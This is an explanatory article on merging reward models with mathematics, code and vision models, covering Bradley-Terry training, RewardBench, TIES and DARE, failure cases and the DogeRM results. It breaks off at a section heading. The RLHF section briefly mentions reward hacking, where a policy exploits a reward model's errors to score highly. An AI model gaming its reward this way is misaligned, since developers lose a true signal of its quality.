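# Model merging as an alternative to training reward models on preference data

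## What reward models, judges and merged models are

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number rating the answer's quality. Companies that build chatbots use these numbers to train their models and to choose between candidate answers. Developers usually train a reward model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label from a person or an AI showing which answer is better. Model merging is another way to obtain a reward model, or at least to improve one. It combines existing models' weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Researchers have used it to give reward models knowledge of mathematics, programming and images without collecting new preference data in those areas.

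### What a reward model does

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

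The scores are also useful when no policy is being trained. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat models often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation on a single query.

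A reward model is an ordinary language model with a different last layer. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and its output layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a reward head, a small layer that converts the same representation into one score. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a single linear layer applied to the representation at the last token. Everything beneath the head comes from the pretrained model. A reward model and a mathematics model built from the same pretrained model therefore have matching weights almost everywhere, and merging depends on this match.

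### Learning from pairs

The standard training method borrows a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that the first of two answers wins is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

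loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the answer that the annotator chose and 0.4 to the one she rejected. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of her choice is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If she had chosen the other answer, the difference would be −0.8, the predicted probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The push on the score difference is proportional to the predicted probability of the answer she rejected, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change the weights.

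The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. A score of 1.2 therefore means little on its own, and reward models from separate training runs may have quite different zero points.

(A reader who goes to the merging literature will find a different formula in Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, who apply σ to each score separately and take the logarithm of the difference. That expression has no value whenever the rejected answer scores higher, so it is presumably a misprint.)

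### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge keeps the language model's normal output layer and writes its verdict as text. Its prompt contains instructions, a question and one or more answers, and it usually writes an explanation before the verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to end with one of three codes, which stand for a win by the first assistant, a win by the second, or a tie.

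Any capable language model can act as a judge in this way without further training, though some developers train models specially for the job. Adding a criterion may take only a new sentence in the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria are fixed in its weights. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists further problems with reward models that have a scalar head. Their single number comes without an explanation, and training the head can distort what the pretrained model had learned, which worsens performance on unfamiliar material. The same survey mentions that generative judges can be biased towards their own writing and towards answers in a particular position. They are also slower, since they must write out an explanation, while a reward model reads the text once.

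Researchers have not settled which type is more accurate. Lambert's textbook says that generative judges tend to score lower on tests designed for reward models, while Pan and colleagues say they generalise better to new kinds of data. In the *RewardBench 2* ranking (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a scalar reward model with only 8 billion weights came first with 84.1%. Generative judges with 72 and 70 billion weights followed with 82.1% and 80.5%, and they cost much more to run.

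### Why preference data is expensive and specialist models are free

Someone has to read both answers in every pair and choose between them. Lambert describes how laboratories buy these preference labels from specialist vendors. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to throw away much of the early batches while the two sides agree on what they want. He puts a smaller contract at roughly $500,000. Buyers have to reserve annotators for mathematics or code weeks in advance, because few can do the work.

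The problem is worse in expert subjects, because choosing between two proofs or two readings of a contract takes relevant training, while almost anyone can say which of two holiday itineraries is more helpful. Lin and colleagues give this as their reason for trying merging, and note that most public preference datasets cover no particular field. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues worked around the same shortage by having ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the role of a practitioner in each of four fields (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art). For each field, they treated the answer from that field's simulated practitioner as better than the others, which gave them 52,000 comparisons without any human labeling.

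This kind of AI labelling has since become routine, which weakens the argument from cost. Lambert reports that in academic experiments AI-labelled preference data performs about as well as human data, although the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. But an AI labeller must be accurate enough in a subject to identify the right answer, so it helps least in subjects with the fewest experts.

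Fine-tuned models for particular subjects are much easier to find. To fine-tune a model on mathematics, a developer needs problems with one good solution each, and nobody has to compare solutions. Stronger models can write those solutions in bulk, and Lambert thinks machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones for this kind of training. Developers then post the fine-tuned models on public repositories such as Hugging Face. The number of models available there has grown exponentially, according to *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Lin and colleagues, for example, downloaded two mathematics models, MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B. Both are based on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, as is the reward model that Lin and colleagues wanted to improve.

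Reward models were hard to find for a long time. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers rarely released them or tested them rigorously. A year later, there were dozens of open reward models available to merge.

### Merging, and three meanings of "without preference data"

Merging combines two or more parent models into one by computing each weight of the new model from the corresponding weights of the parents. The parents have the same architecture and are normally fine-tuned from one base model. If a weight is 0.20 in a reward model and 0.40 in a mathematics model, an equal merge sets it to 0.30. The merge coefficient, λ, can shift the result towards either parent. Many methods work with task vectors, which are the differences between each fine-tuned model and the base. The arithmetic itself needs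 no training data and no training run. The merged model is the same size as the original, whereas an ensemble keeps every parent, runs them all on each input and combines their outputs. Merging is not guaranteed to work, and Yang and colleagues warn that plain averaging often gives poor results because the parents' changes can interfere with one another.

Papers often claim that merged judges work "without preference data", or with less of it. The phrase covers three situations that require different evidence.

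One parent may already be a reward model or a generative judge, and the merge adds something to it, such as knowledge of a subject or the ability to read images. In DogeRM, for example, the reward model had learned preferences from UltraFeedback, a large general dataset with AI labels, and the mathematics model supplied knowledge of mathematics. The merge avoids the need for *new* preference data on the new subject, though Lin and colleagues note that choosing λ still takes a small set of labelled examples from the target field. The experiment has to show that the merged judge improves on the new subject and keeps its old skills, and ideally that it comes close to a reward model trained on real preference pairs from the field.

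In other work all the parents are reward models or judges. Researchers average several of them to make the scores more reliable, or to combine models that learned different aspects of quality, as Ramé and colleagues did in 2024. Every parent was trained on preference data, so merging saves none of the original labelling. At best it saves a further round of training on all the datasets together, or the need to run several models side by side. The merged model is therefore most naturally compared with the best single parent and with an ensemble of the parents.

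The most ambitious version merges parent models that were never trained on preference labels. None of them has a reward head, so the score must come from something else, such as the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer. Pan and colleagues describe work that computes a reward from how much more likely each token is under a fine-tuned model than under a reference model. Because the merged model inherits no learned preference for better answers, researchers must show that this score tracks answer quality at all before testing whether merging improves it.

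### How researchers test a judge

The most common test is accuracy on labelled pairs. The judge scores both answers and is correct if the better one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the human annotators disagreed with each other. The paper's benchmark, which much of the merging literature uses, favours pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Its four core sections contain 2,985 pairs.

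| Section of RewardBench | Pairs | What the judge must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Strong and weak answers to open-ended requests |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, and polished answers to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and harmful replies; also helpful replies and needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty code in six languages; correct and faulty mathematics |

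A fifth section contains about 17,000 pairs from older test sets and has half the weight of each of the others. Lin and colleagues left it out.

Much of the evidence for merging comes from 447 mathematics pairs, each containing a human reference solution and a wrong solution by a language model. A judge could in principle do well on these pairs by recognising which text a person wrote, without following the mathematics, so a large gain on them is more convincing when a second test confirms it.

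VL-RewardBench applies the paired design to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each item has an image, a question about it and two answers. The questions range from general requests to multi-step reasoning, and many items test whether the judge detects when an answer describes something that is not in the image.

RewardBench soon became too easy for the best models, so Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the model being tested must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A separate set of questions with several correct answers ("Name a color of the rainbow") tests whether the model ranks all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Models score about 20 points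 lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

Researchers can also test judges that give grades, say from 1 to 5, by computing the correlation between their grades and human grades for the same answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. A judge that always grades one point too high still gets a correlation of 1, because the measure depends on the order and spacing of the grades but not on their overall level. Disagreement among the human graders also affects the result.

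Best-of-N uses a reward model to choose among N answers to the same problem. Lin and colleagues had a small chat model write 16 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and counted how often the reward model picked a correct one. The maximum possible score is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 answers is right, and the sensible baseline is a random pick. If the maximum is low, as it was on the programming problems they also tried, even an excellent reward model can add little.

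A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs predicts how well it will work in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The correlation was weaker for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could still produce a worse policy if it and the policy came from different model families.

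## How weights are merged, and which models can be merged

Most merged reward models are made with weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, or with a combination of two of these methods. Each method applies the same few lines of arithmetic to every weight in the network.

### The four recipes

Weighted averaging needs only the parents. Let θ_RM stand for all the weights of a reward model and θ_M for those of a mathematics model. Then

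θ_merge = λ θ_M + (1 − λ) θ_RM.

At λ = 0 the result is the original reward model, and at λ = 1 every averaged weight comes from the mathematics model.

Task arithmetic starts from the base model. It first computes each parent's task vector, τ = θ_parent − θ_base. It then scales the task vectors and adds them to the base:

θ_merge = θ_base + λ (τ_RM + τ_M).

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) points out that adding a single task vector to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A developer can also give each parent its own coefficient. If the coefficients are λ and 1 − λ, the base weights cancel and the formula becomes weighted averaging, which is why Lin and colleagues call their averaging a form of task arithmetic. The two methods differ when the coefficients don't add up to 1. If both are 1, for example, the merged model includes each parent's changes in full.

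*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the base term out of its printed merging formula, and out of those for TIES and DARE. Taken literally, these formulas would produce a network made only of the small changes, without the pretrained weights. But the merged judges worked, and the team made them with MergeKit, a widely used merging program, so the error is presumably only in the write-up.

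TIES deals with two kinds of interference. Fine-tuning leaves behind many tiny changes that are mostly noise, and two parents may push the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) trims the tiny changes and then settles the disagreements. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) spells out the steps. The program keeps the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the parents' remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. It then averages only the changes that have this sign, scales the average and adds it to the base:

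θ_merge = θ_base + λ · (1/|A|) · Σ τ̂ᵢ, summed over the parents i in A.

Here τ̂ᵢ is parent i's trimmed change to the weight, A is the set of parents whose change has the chosen sign, and |A| is the number of parents in A. The table gives an example with four invented weights, and every entry is a change relative to the base. In this example, TIES keeps the three largest of each parent's four changes.

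| Weight | Reward model | Mathematics model | Average, λ = 0.5 | Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.24 | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| 4 | −0.16 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.16 |

The two parent models change weight 2 in opposite directions. TIES keeps the reward model's larger change in full and discards the smaller one, while averaging leaves less than a third of the larger change. Weight 3 changes almost only in the mathematics model, and averaging cuts that change roughly in half.

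DARE randomly removes some of the changes in each task vector before a merge. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p, which preserves each change's expected value. With p = 0.9, for example, a change of 0.02 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.2. Task arithmetic or TIES then combines the resulting vectors. These vectors conflict less often because, at p = 0.9, two models' changes to the same weight are both kept only 1% of the time.

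A model can lose 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to it and still function. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, compared each layer's internal representations before and after the deletion and found cosine similarities above 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Dropping changes without the division by 1 − p usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as p rose.

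### What is particular to reward models

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* covers only models that need no new parameters for a new task. This excludes reward models, because they need a reward head. The head can't be averaged with the mathematics model's output layer because it has a single row of weights, while the output layer has one for every token in the vocabulary.

Lin and colleagues solve this by treating the model as three parts. They average the transformer layers, which make up most of the network, with the formula above. They copy the reward head unchanged from the reward model and discard the mathematics model's output layer. The third part is the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token. The parents' vocabularies can differ slightly, because developers often add special tokens during fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues average the embeddings of tokens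 that both parents have and copy any other token's embedding from the parent that has it.

Li and colleagues follow MergeKit's rules for embeddings instead. If a token is in the base model, they use the base model's embedding, even if the parents changed it. If it isn't, they use the embedding from the one parent that has the token, or the average if both do. They skip the first rule for plain weighted averaging because that method doesn't load the base model. Their merged judge must also process images, so they copy the vision-language parent's image encoder and the adapter that connects it to the language model.

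### A worked example

Suppose a model scores an answer by multiplying its correctness and its warmth each by a weight, then adding the results. The reward model gives correctness a weight of 0.2 and warmth a weight of 1.0, so its score depends mostly on warmth. The mathematics model gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and warmth a weight of 0.1. Answer A is correct but curt, with correctness 1 and warmth 0.3. Answer B is wrong but friendly, with correctness 0 and warmth 0.9.

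| λ | Weight on correctness | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.659 | 0.657 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.685 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1 (mathematics model) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.09 |

The reward model scores the wrong answer higher. At λ = 0.35, the value Lin and colleagues used for their main results, the weight on correctness is 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.48 and the weight on warmth is 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.685. With these weights, A scores higher than B. The difference between their scores (A minus B) is 1.34λ − 0.4, so the ranking changes just below λ = 0.30.

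The merge only narrowly reverses the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the original reward model gives A a 40% chance of being the preferred answer, and the merged model gives it 52%. The merged model is also less sensitive to warmth. If two equally correct answers have warmth 0.9 and 0.3, the original reward model scores them 0.60 apart and the merged model only 0.41 apart. Both models rank the two answers in the same order, but when the difference in warmth is smaller, a slight advantage in correctness could now make the merged model prefer the less warm answer.

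The example makes merging look safer than it is, because a real mathematics model has no reward head to produce a score, and a real network has no single weight for correctness. The merged model's score is v · h, where h is the internal representation of the prompt and answer and v is the reward head's row of weights. Merging changes the layers, and therefore h, but keeps the v that was trained to fit the unmerged reward model's representations. If the mathematics model encodes information about correctness in a part of h to which v gives no weight, that information enters the merged network but doesn't affect the score.

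One regularity makes this easier to think about. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes how, at each layer, the representation in a merged model often comes close to the corresponding combination of the parents' representations. Where that holds at the last layer, the merged score is approximately

λ (v · h_M) + (1 − λ) (v · h_RM).

The first term is the score the reward model's head would give if it were attached to the mathematics model, which it was not trained for. The second is the reward model's ordinary score. The toy's mathematics weights therefore represent what the reward head can extract from the mathematics model, and only experiments can show whether that is useful. As λ grows, the untrained combination counts for more. Lin and colleagues did find that accuracy fell at large λ, and they recommend values between 0.2 and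 0.5.

### Why averaging can work

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and nonlinear functions, and averaging the insides of two such chains has no obvious right to produce anything sensible. The simplest reason that it can is that small changes to a smooth function roughly add up. Let f be some output of the network. Expanding f around the base weights to second order gives

f(θ_base + τ_A + τ_B) − f(θ_base) ≈ (effect of τ_A alone) + (effect of τ_B alone) + τ_Aᵀ H τ_B,

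where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. If the last term is small, the merged model gets both parents' improvements. That term is a product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than either of them as they get smaller.

A network with two weights shows the difference. Let f = a × b, with both weights at 1 in the base model. One parent raises a to 1.1 and the other raises b to 1.1, so each outputs 1.1. Adding their effects predicts 1.2 for the merge, and the true value is 1.21. If each parent had raised its weight to 3 instead, the prediction would be 5 and the true value 9.

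A second line of work looks at the training loss. Two sets of weights are linearly mode connected if the loss stays about as low all along the straight line between them as it is at the two ends. A weighted average of the two is a point on this line, so if both models were trained for the same task, every such average will do that task well. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with the term, which comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Others had already found that curved low-loss paths join separately trained networks. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), Frankle and colleagues found that when two training runs of a large vision network share their first epochs (passes through the data), they end up in the same linearly connected region.

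Language models fine-tuned from the same base share all of pretraining, far more than a few epochs, so they probably sit in a common region, though the vision result doesn't guarantee it. Linear mode connectivity also concerns a single loss, while a reward model and a mathematics model minimise different ones, so the theory doesn't directly cover merging them. Cross-task linearity is closer to what a merged judge needs, but it's an observed tendency that can fail for a particular pair of models.

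### When it fails

Models with different architectures have no matching weights to average. Lin and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and mention evolutionary model merging as a proposed workaround. To repeat their experiment on the Mistral architecture, they had to find both a Mistral reward model and a Mistral mathematics model.

Equal shapes aren't enough either, because two networks can behave identically but have their hidden units in a different order. For example, two tiny networks might each compute 0.2 × correctness + 1.0 × warmth. In the first, hidden unit 1 detects correctness and hidden unit 2 detects warmth. In the second, the units are swapped, along with their outgoing weights. If we average the networks weight by weight, each hidden unit detects half correctness and half warmth, and each outgoing weight is 0.6. The merged network then computes 0.6 × correctness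 + 0.6 × warmth, unlike either original.

Separately pretrained networks are unlikely to represent the same feature in the same unit, and each layer has thousands of units that could be in a different order. Methods such as Git Re-Basin try to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. The papers on merged judges avoid the problem by merging models that share a common base. Li and colleagues could merge an 8-billion-weight text reward model with an 11-billion-weight vision model because the language part of both comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Meta also left the vision model's language weights unchanged while training its image adapter.

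Merging models that share a base can still fail if training has moved them too far from it. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) took a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained a separate copy for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They trained every weight on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

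| Average BLEU over four languages | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Specialists, each on its own language | 18.2 | 32.6 |
| One model trained jointly on the four languages | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Merge by task arithmetic | 2.4 | 21.4 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.3 | 22.1 |

Merging the four models that write English kept a good part of their skill and beat joint training, but merging the four that write different languages destroyed nearly all of it. Gain and colleagues found that all the specialists used almost the same neurons, and that the problem was in the last layer. They compared that layer's representations of the translated text with the base model's, using a score where 1 means the same geometry. The models that write English scored between 0.69 and 0.82, and the others between 0.15 and 0.29.

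The base model's weakness in the Indian languages also hurt the merges. When Gain and colleagues tried German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the base model already handled better, the best merge scored 20.9, compared with 19.4 for the base model and 24.8 for the specialists. They also trained new Indian-language specialists with smaller updates, using LoRA, which freezes the base model and learns a compact add-on for each weight matrix. These specialists were about as good as the fully trained ones, but merging them still failed, with scores below 0.1.

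Translation is a very different task from judging, but damage to the last layer is also a concern when merging reward models, because a reward head takes its input from that layer. Preference training has adapted the layer to scoring in one parent, while training on solutions has adapted it to predicting the next token in the other. Lin and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, merged it like any other layer and still got usable judges, so their parents' last layers can't have diverged as much as those of the translation models.

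### Parents trained by reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues used mathematics models trained on worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Many newer ones are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those that reach the right answer or pass the tests. Developers now train many generative judges in much the same way, rewarding the judge when its verdict agrees with the label. Either model in a merge may therefore have been trained by reinforcement learning, and three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether such models merge as well as supervised ones.

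Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a discouraging result in *Sparsity Curse*. They downloaded three models trained with reinforcement learning and two trained with supervised learning, all descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They merged the models in pairs and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Pair merged (GSM8K accuracy, %) | Mean of parents | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
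|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 89.1 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 83.2 |
| RL: MATH-RL and GPG | 85.8 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| RL: Oat-Zero and GPG | 87.5 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Supervised: Aryabhata and Satori | 86.5 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Every merge of supervised models beat both of its parents, but every merge of models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the base model, which scores 86.0. The drop was steeper on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the reinforcement-learning merges fell 9 to 32 points below their parents' mean.

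This contrast rests on one supervised pair and is less clear in smaller models. Among models with 1.5 billion weights, task arithmetic raised GSM8K accuracy for two of the three reinforcement-learned pairs and lowered it by 8 points for the supervised pair. On MATH, all the standard merges scored below their parents' mean, supervised or not. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that properly matched supervised and reinforcement-learned models are hard to find, so differences in training data may explain some of the gap.

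Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to which weights each training run changes, and in what direction. In the 7-billion-weight models, reinforcement learning left between 47% and 86% of the weights unchanged, compared with 3% and 22% for the two supervised parents. The changes from separate runs were nearly perpendicular to each other. Wu and colleagues' method, SAR-Merging, deals with weights that the parents changed in opposite directions. It keeps the change from the parent whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight, which it estimates from a small set of labelled problems. With this method, the three pairs reached 86.6%, 87.3% and 83.6%. Only the second beat its parents' mean, and the paper reports that the merged model still usually trails its better parent.

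In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). All three were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for coding, one for using software tools and one for remembering long documents. Training had changed only 3.2% of the base model's weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool agent and 54.3% in the memory agent. Many of these changes were to weights that stayed the same in the other two agents, so averaging the three models divides those changes by three, which Yuan and colleagues call signal dilution. To test its effect, they added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. When they reduced those changes from full strength to a third, the agent's performance in its own field fell sharply.

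Their method, RAM, averages a weight's changes only if at least two agents changed it, and otherwise keeps the single change at full size. A variant called RAM+ enlarges the single changes by up to 20% to make up for what averaging loses elsewhere. Over twelve tests, the mean scores were 57.8 for the best specialist, 58.3 for task arithmetic, 60.0 for TIES, 63.3 for DARE with task arithmetic, 64.8 for RAM and 66.6 for RAM+. RAM+'s enlargement setting was the best of five they compared on these same tests, so part of its lead over RAM may be luck.

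*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares merging with joint training, which neither of the previous two studies did. McClendon trained one LoRA specialist on the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps, another on the medium tasks, and a third model on both sets together. All three started from Qwen3-8B and used the same reinforcement learning recipe. On 168 new tasks, the base model completed 6.6%, the specialists 12.5% and 13.7%, a TIES merge of the two 14.3%, a RAM+ merge 15.5%, and the jointly trained model 16.1%.

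The merges and the joint model are statistically tied, but the test can't detect small differences. The 95% interval for the joint model alone runs from 10.7% to 21.4%, and each model comes from a single training run. A finer measure, the share of each task's checks that a model passes, does separate them. Joint training scored 0.54, the merges scored 0.45 and 0.46, and the medium-task specialist alone scored 0.52. McClendon reads this as a small loss of partial progress and warns against making more of it, since the order of the models changes with the measure. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the tie as proof that merging doesn't reduce performance.

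He also found that the cosine similarity between the specialists' task vectors was between 0.06 and 0.10, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Random adapters of the same shape gave less than 0.0001, and two checkpoints from a single run gave about 0.8, so the specialists shared a little learning but their weights changed mostly independently.

The three studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. Wu and colleagues merged models that were already good at one skill and tested whether the merged model was still good at it. Yuan and colleagues averaged scores over three skills, so a merged model could fall well short of a specialist at that specialist's own skill and still beat it overall. Their task-arithmetic merge scored 69.5 on a tool-use test, against 89.0 for the tool agent, and 69.5 on a memory test, against 78.9 for the memory agent. It slightly outscored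 the coding agent at coding, and its overall average was just above that of the best specialist. McClendon's test was too small to detect a loss of a few points.

Some results conflict with the proposed explanations. Signal dilution can't account for the failures that Wu and colleagues saw, because RAM+ did worse than plain averaging on all three of the same 7-billion-weight pairs. They suggest that RAM worked for Yuan and colleagues because training had changed more of those agents' weights. That fits the tool and memory agents but not the coding agent, whose update was sparser than any in Wu and colleagues' own study. Perpendicular task vectors don't predict failure, since McClendon's were perpendicular and merged acceptably.

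The second-order formula suggests why the angle is such a poor guide to how well models merge. The interaction term τ_Aᵀ H τ_B depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on how sensitive the network is to the weights involved, and it can be large even when the vectors are perpendicular. McClendon merged his specialists after only five rounds of reinforcement learning, whereas Wu and colleagues merged finished public models, so a shorter distance from the base may explain his milder result. Distance can't be the only factor, though, because in the 7-billion-weight comparison the supervised parents had changed many more weights and merged better. Merging early and late checkpoints from matched supervised and reinforcement-learned runs would help separate the effect of distance from that of the training method.

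All the parent models in these studies produce solutions or actions, so applying the results to judges is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is smallest for two generative judges that were both trained by reinforcement learning, because they would closely resemble the pairs in Wu and colleagues' table. A reward model with a scalar head learns from labelled pairs by ordinary gradient descent, so the risk comes from the model it is merged with. For example, a developer who follows Lin and colleagues' recipe but replaces MetaMath with a stronger mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning is using a kind of parent that they did not test.

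## Adding maths and coding knowledge to a reward model

In July 2024, Lin and colleagues posted the first version of DogeRM (short for "domain knowledge merged reward model"), which introduced the idea of giving a reward model new subject knowledge by merging. Other researchers had already averaged reward models with one another, but DogeRM appears to be the first published merge of a reward model with models that had never been trained on preference labels. Li and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their later work on images.

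### The LLaMA-2 experiment

Lin and colleagues trained their own reward model. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions, using 10,000 examples from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They then trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, whose 64,000 prompts come from chat and instruction datasets. The two stages took ten hours.

The subject knowledge came from three models. MetaMath-7B was trained on new problems derived from GSM8K and from the harder competition problems of MATH. MAmmoTH-7B was trained on a broader mixture of mathematics problems. For programming, Lin and colleagues couldn't find an open model with a documented training history, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on about 185,000 coding examples. The resulting model solved 31.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 15.9% for the instruction-tuned model from which the reward model was built.

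The table gives accuracy in percent, which for best-of-16 is the share of problems on which the reward model picked a correct answer. Merges with one subject model use λ = 0.35. The last column shows a three-way merge with weights of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model.

| Test | Reward model alone | + MetaMath | + MAmmoTH | + code model | + MAmmoTH and code model |
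|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 85.2 |
| RewardBench, code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 | – |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 | – |
| RewardBench, Safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 | – |
| Auto-J Eval, mathematics | 84.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Auto-J Eval, code | 76.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
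| Auto-J Eval, other subjects | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 | – |
| Best-of-16, GSM8K | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | – | 39.5 |
| Best-of-16, MBPP (Python problems) | 17.2 | – | – | 17.2 | 17.0 |

The MAmmoTH merge ranks about 76 more of RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs correctly than the original model does, a gain too large to be luck. The evidence from Auto-J Eval, a second set of labelled pairs, is much weaker. Its mathematics scores of 84.4 and 87.5 match 27 and 28 correct answers out of 32, so the whole improvement may be a single pair. Its code scores fit a set of 84 pairs, of which the merges rank three to five more correctly than the original model does.

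In the best-of-16 test, merging with either mathematics model raised the reward model's accuracy on GSM8K by about five points. Merging with the code model made no difference on MBPP. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the low maximum possible score on these problems, but their sampling settings probably contributed. They used a temperature of 1.0 for GSM8K, which gives varied answers, but 0.1 for MBPP, which makes the 16 programs nearly identical and leaves the reward model little to choose between. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence about whether merging helps to choose code.

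The three-way merge kept all of MAmmoTH's gain in mathematics, even though MAmmoTH's weight fell from 0.35 to 0.2. But it did slightly worse than either two-way merge on RewardBench's code pairs, so adding the code model to the MAmmoTH merge did not help there.

### What the reward model lost

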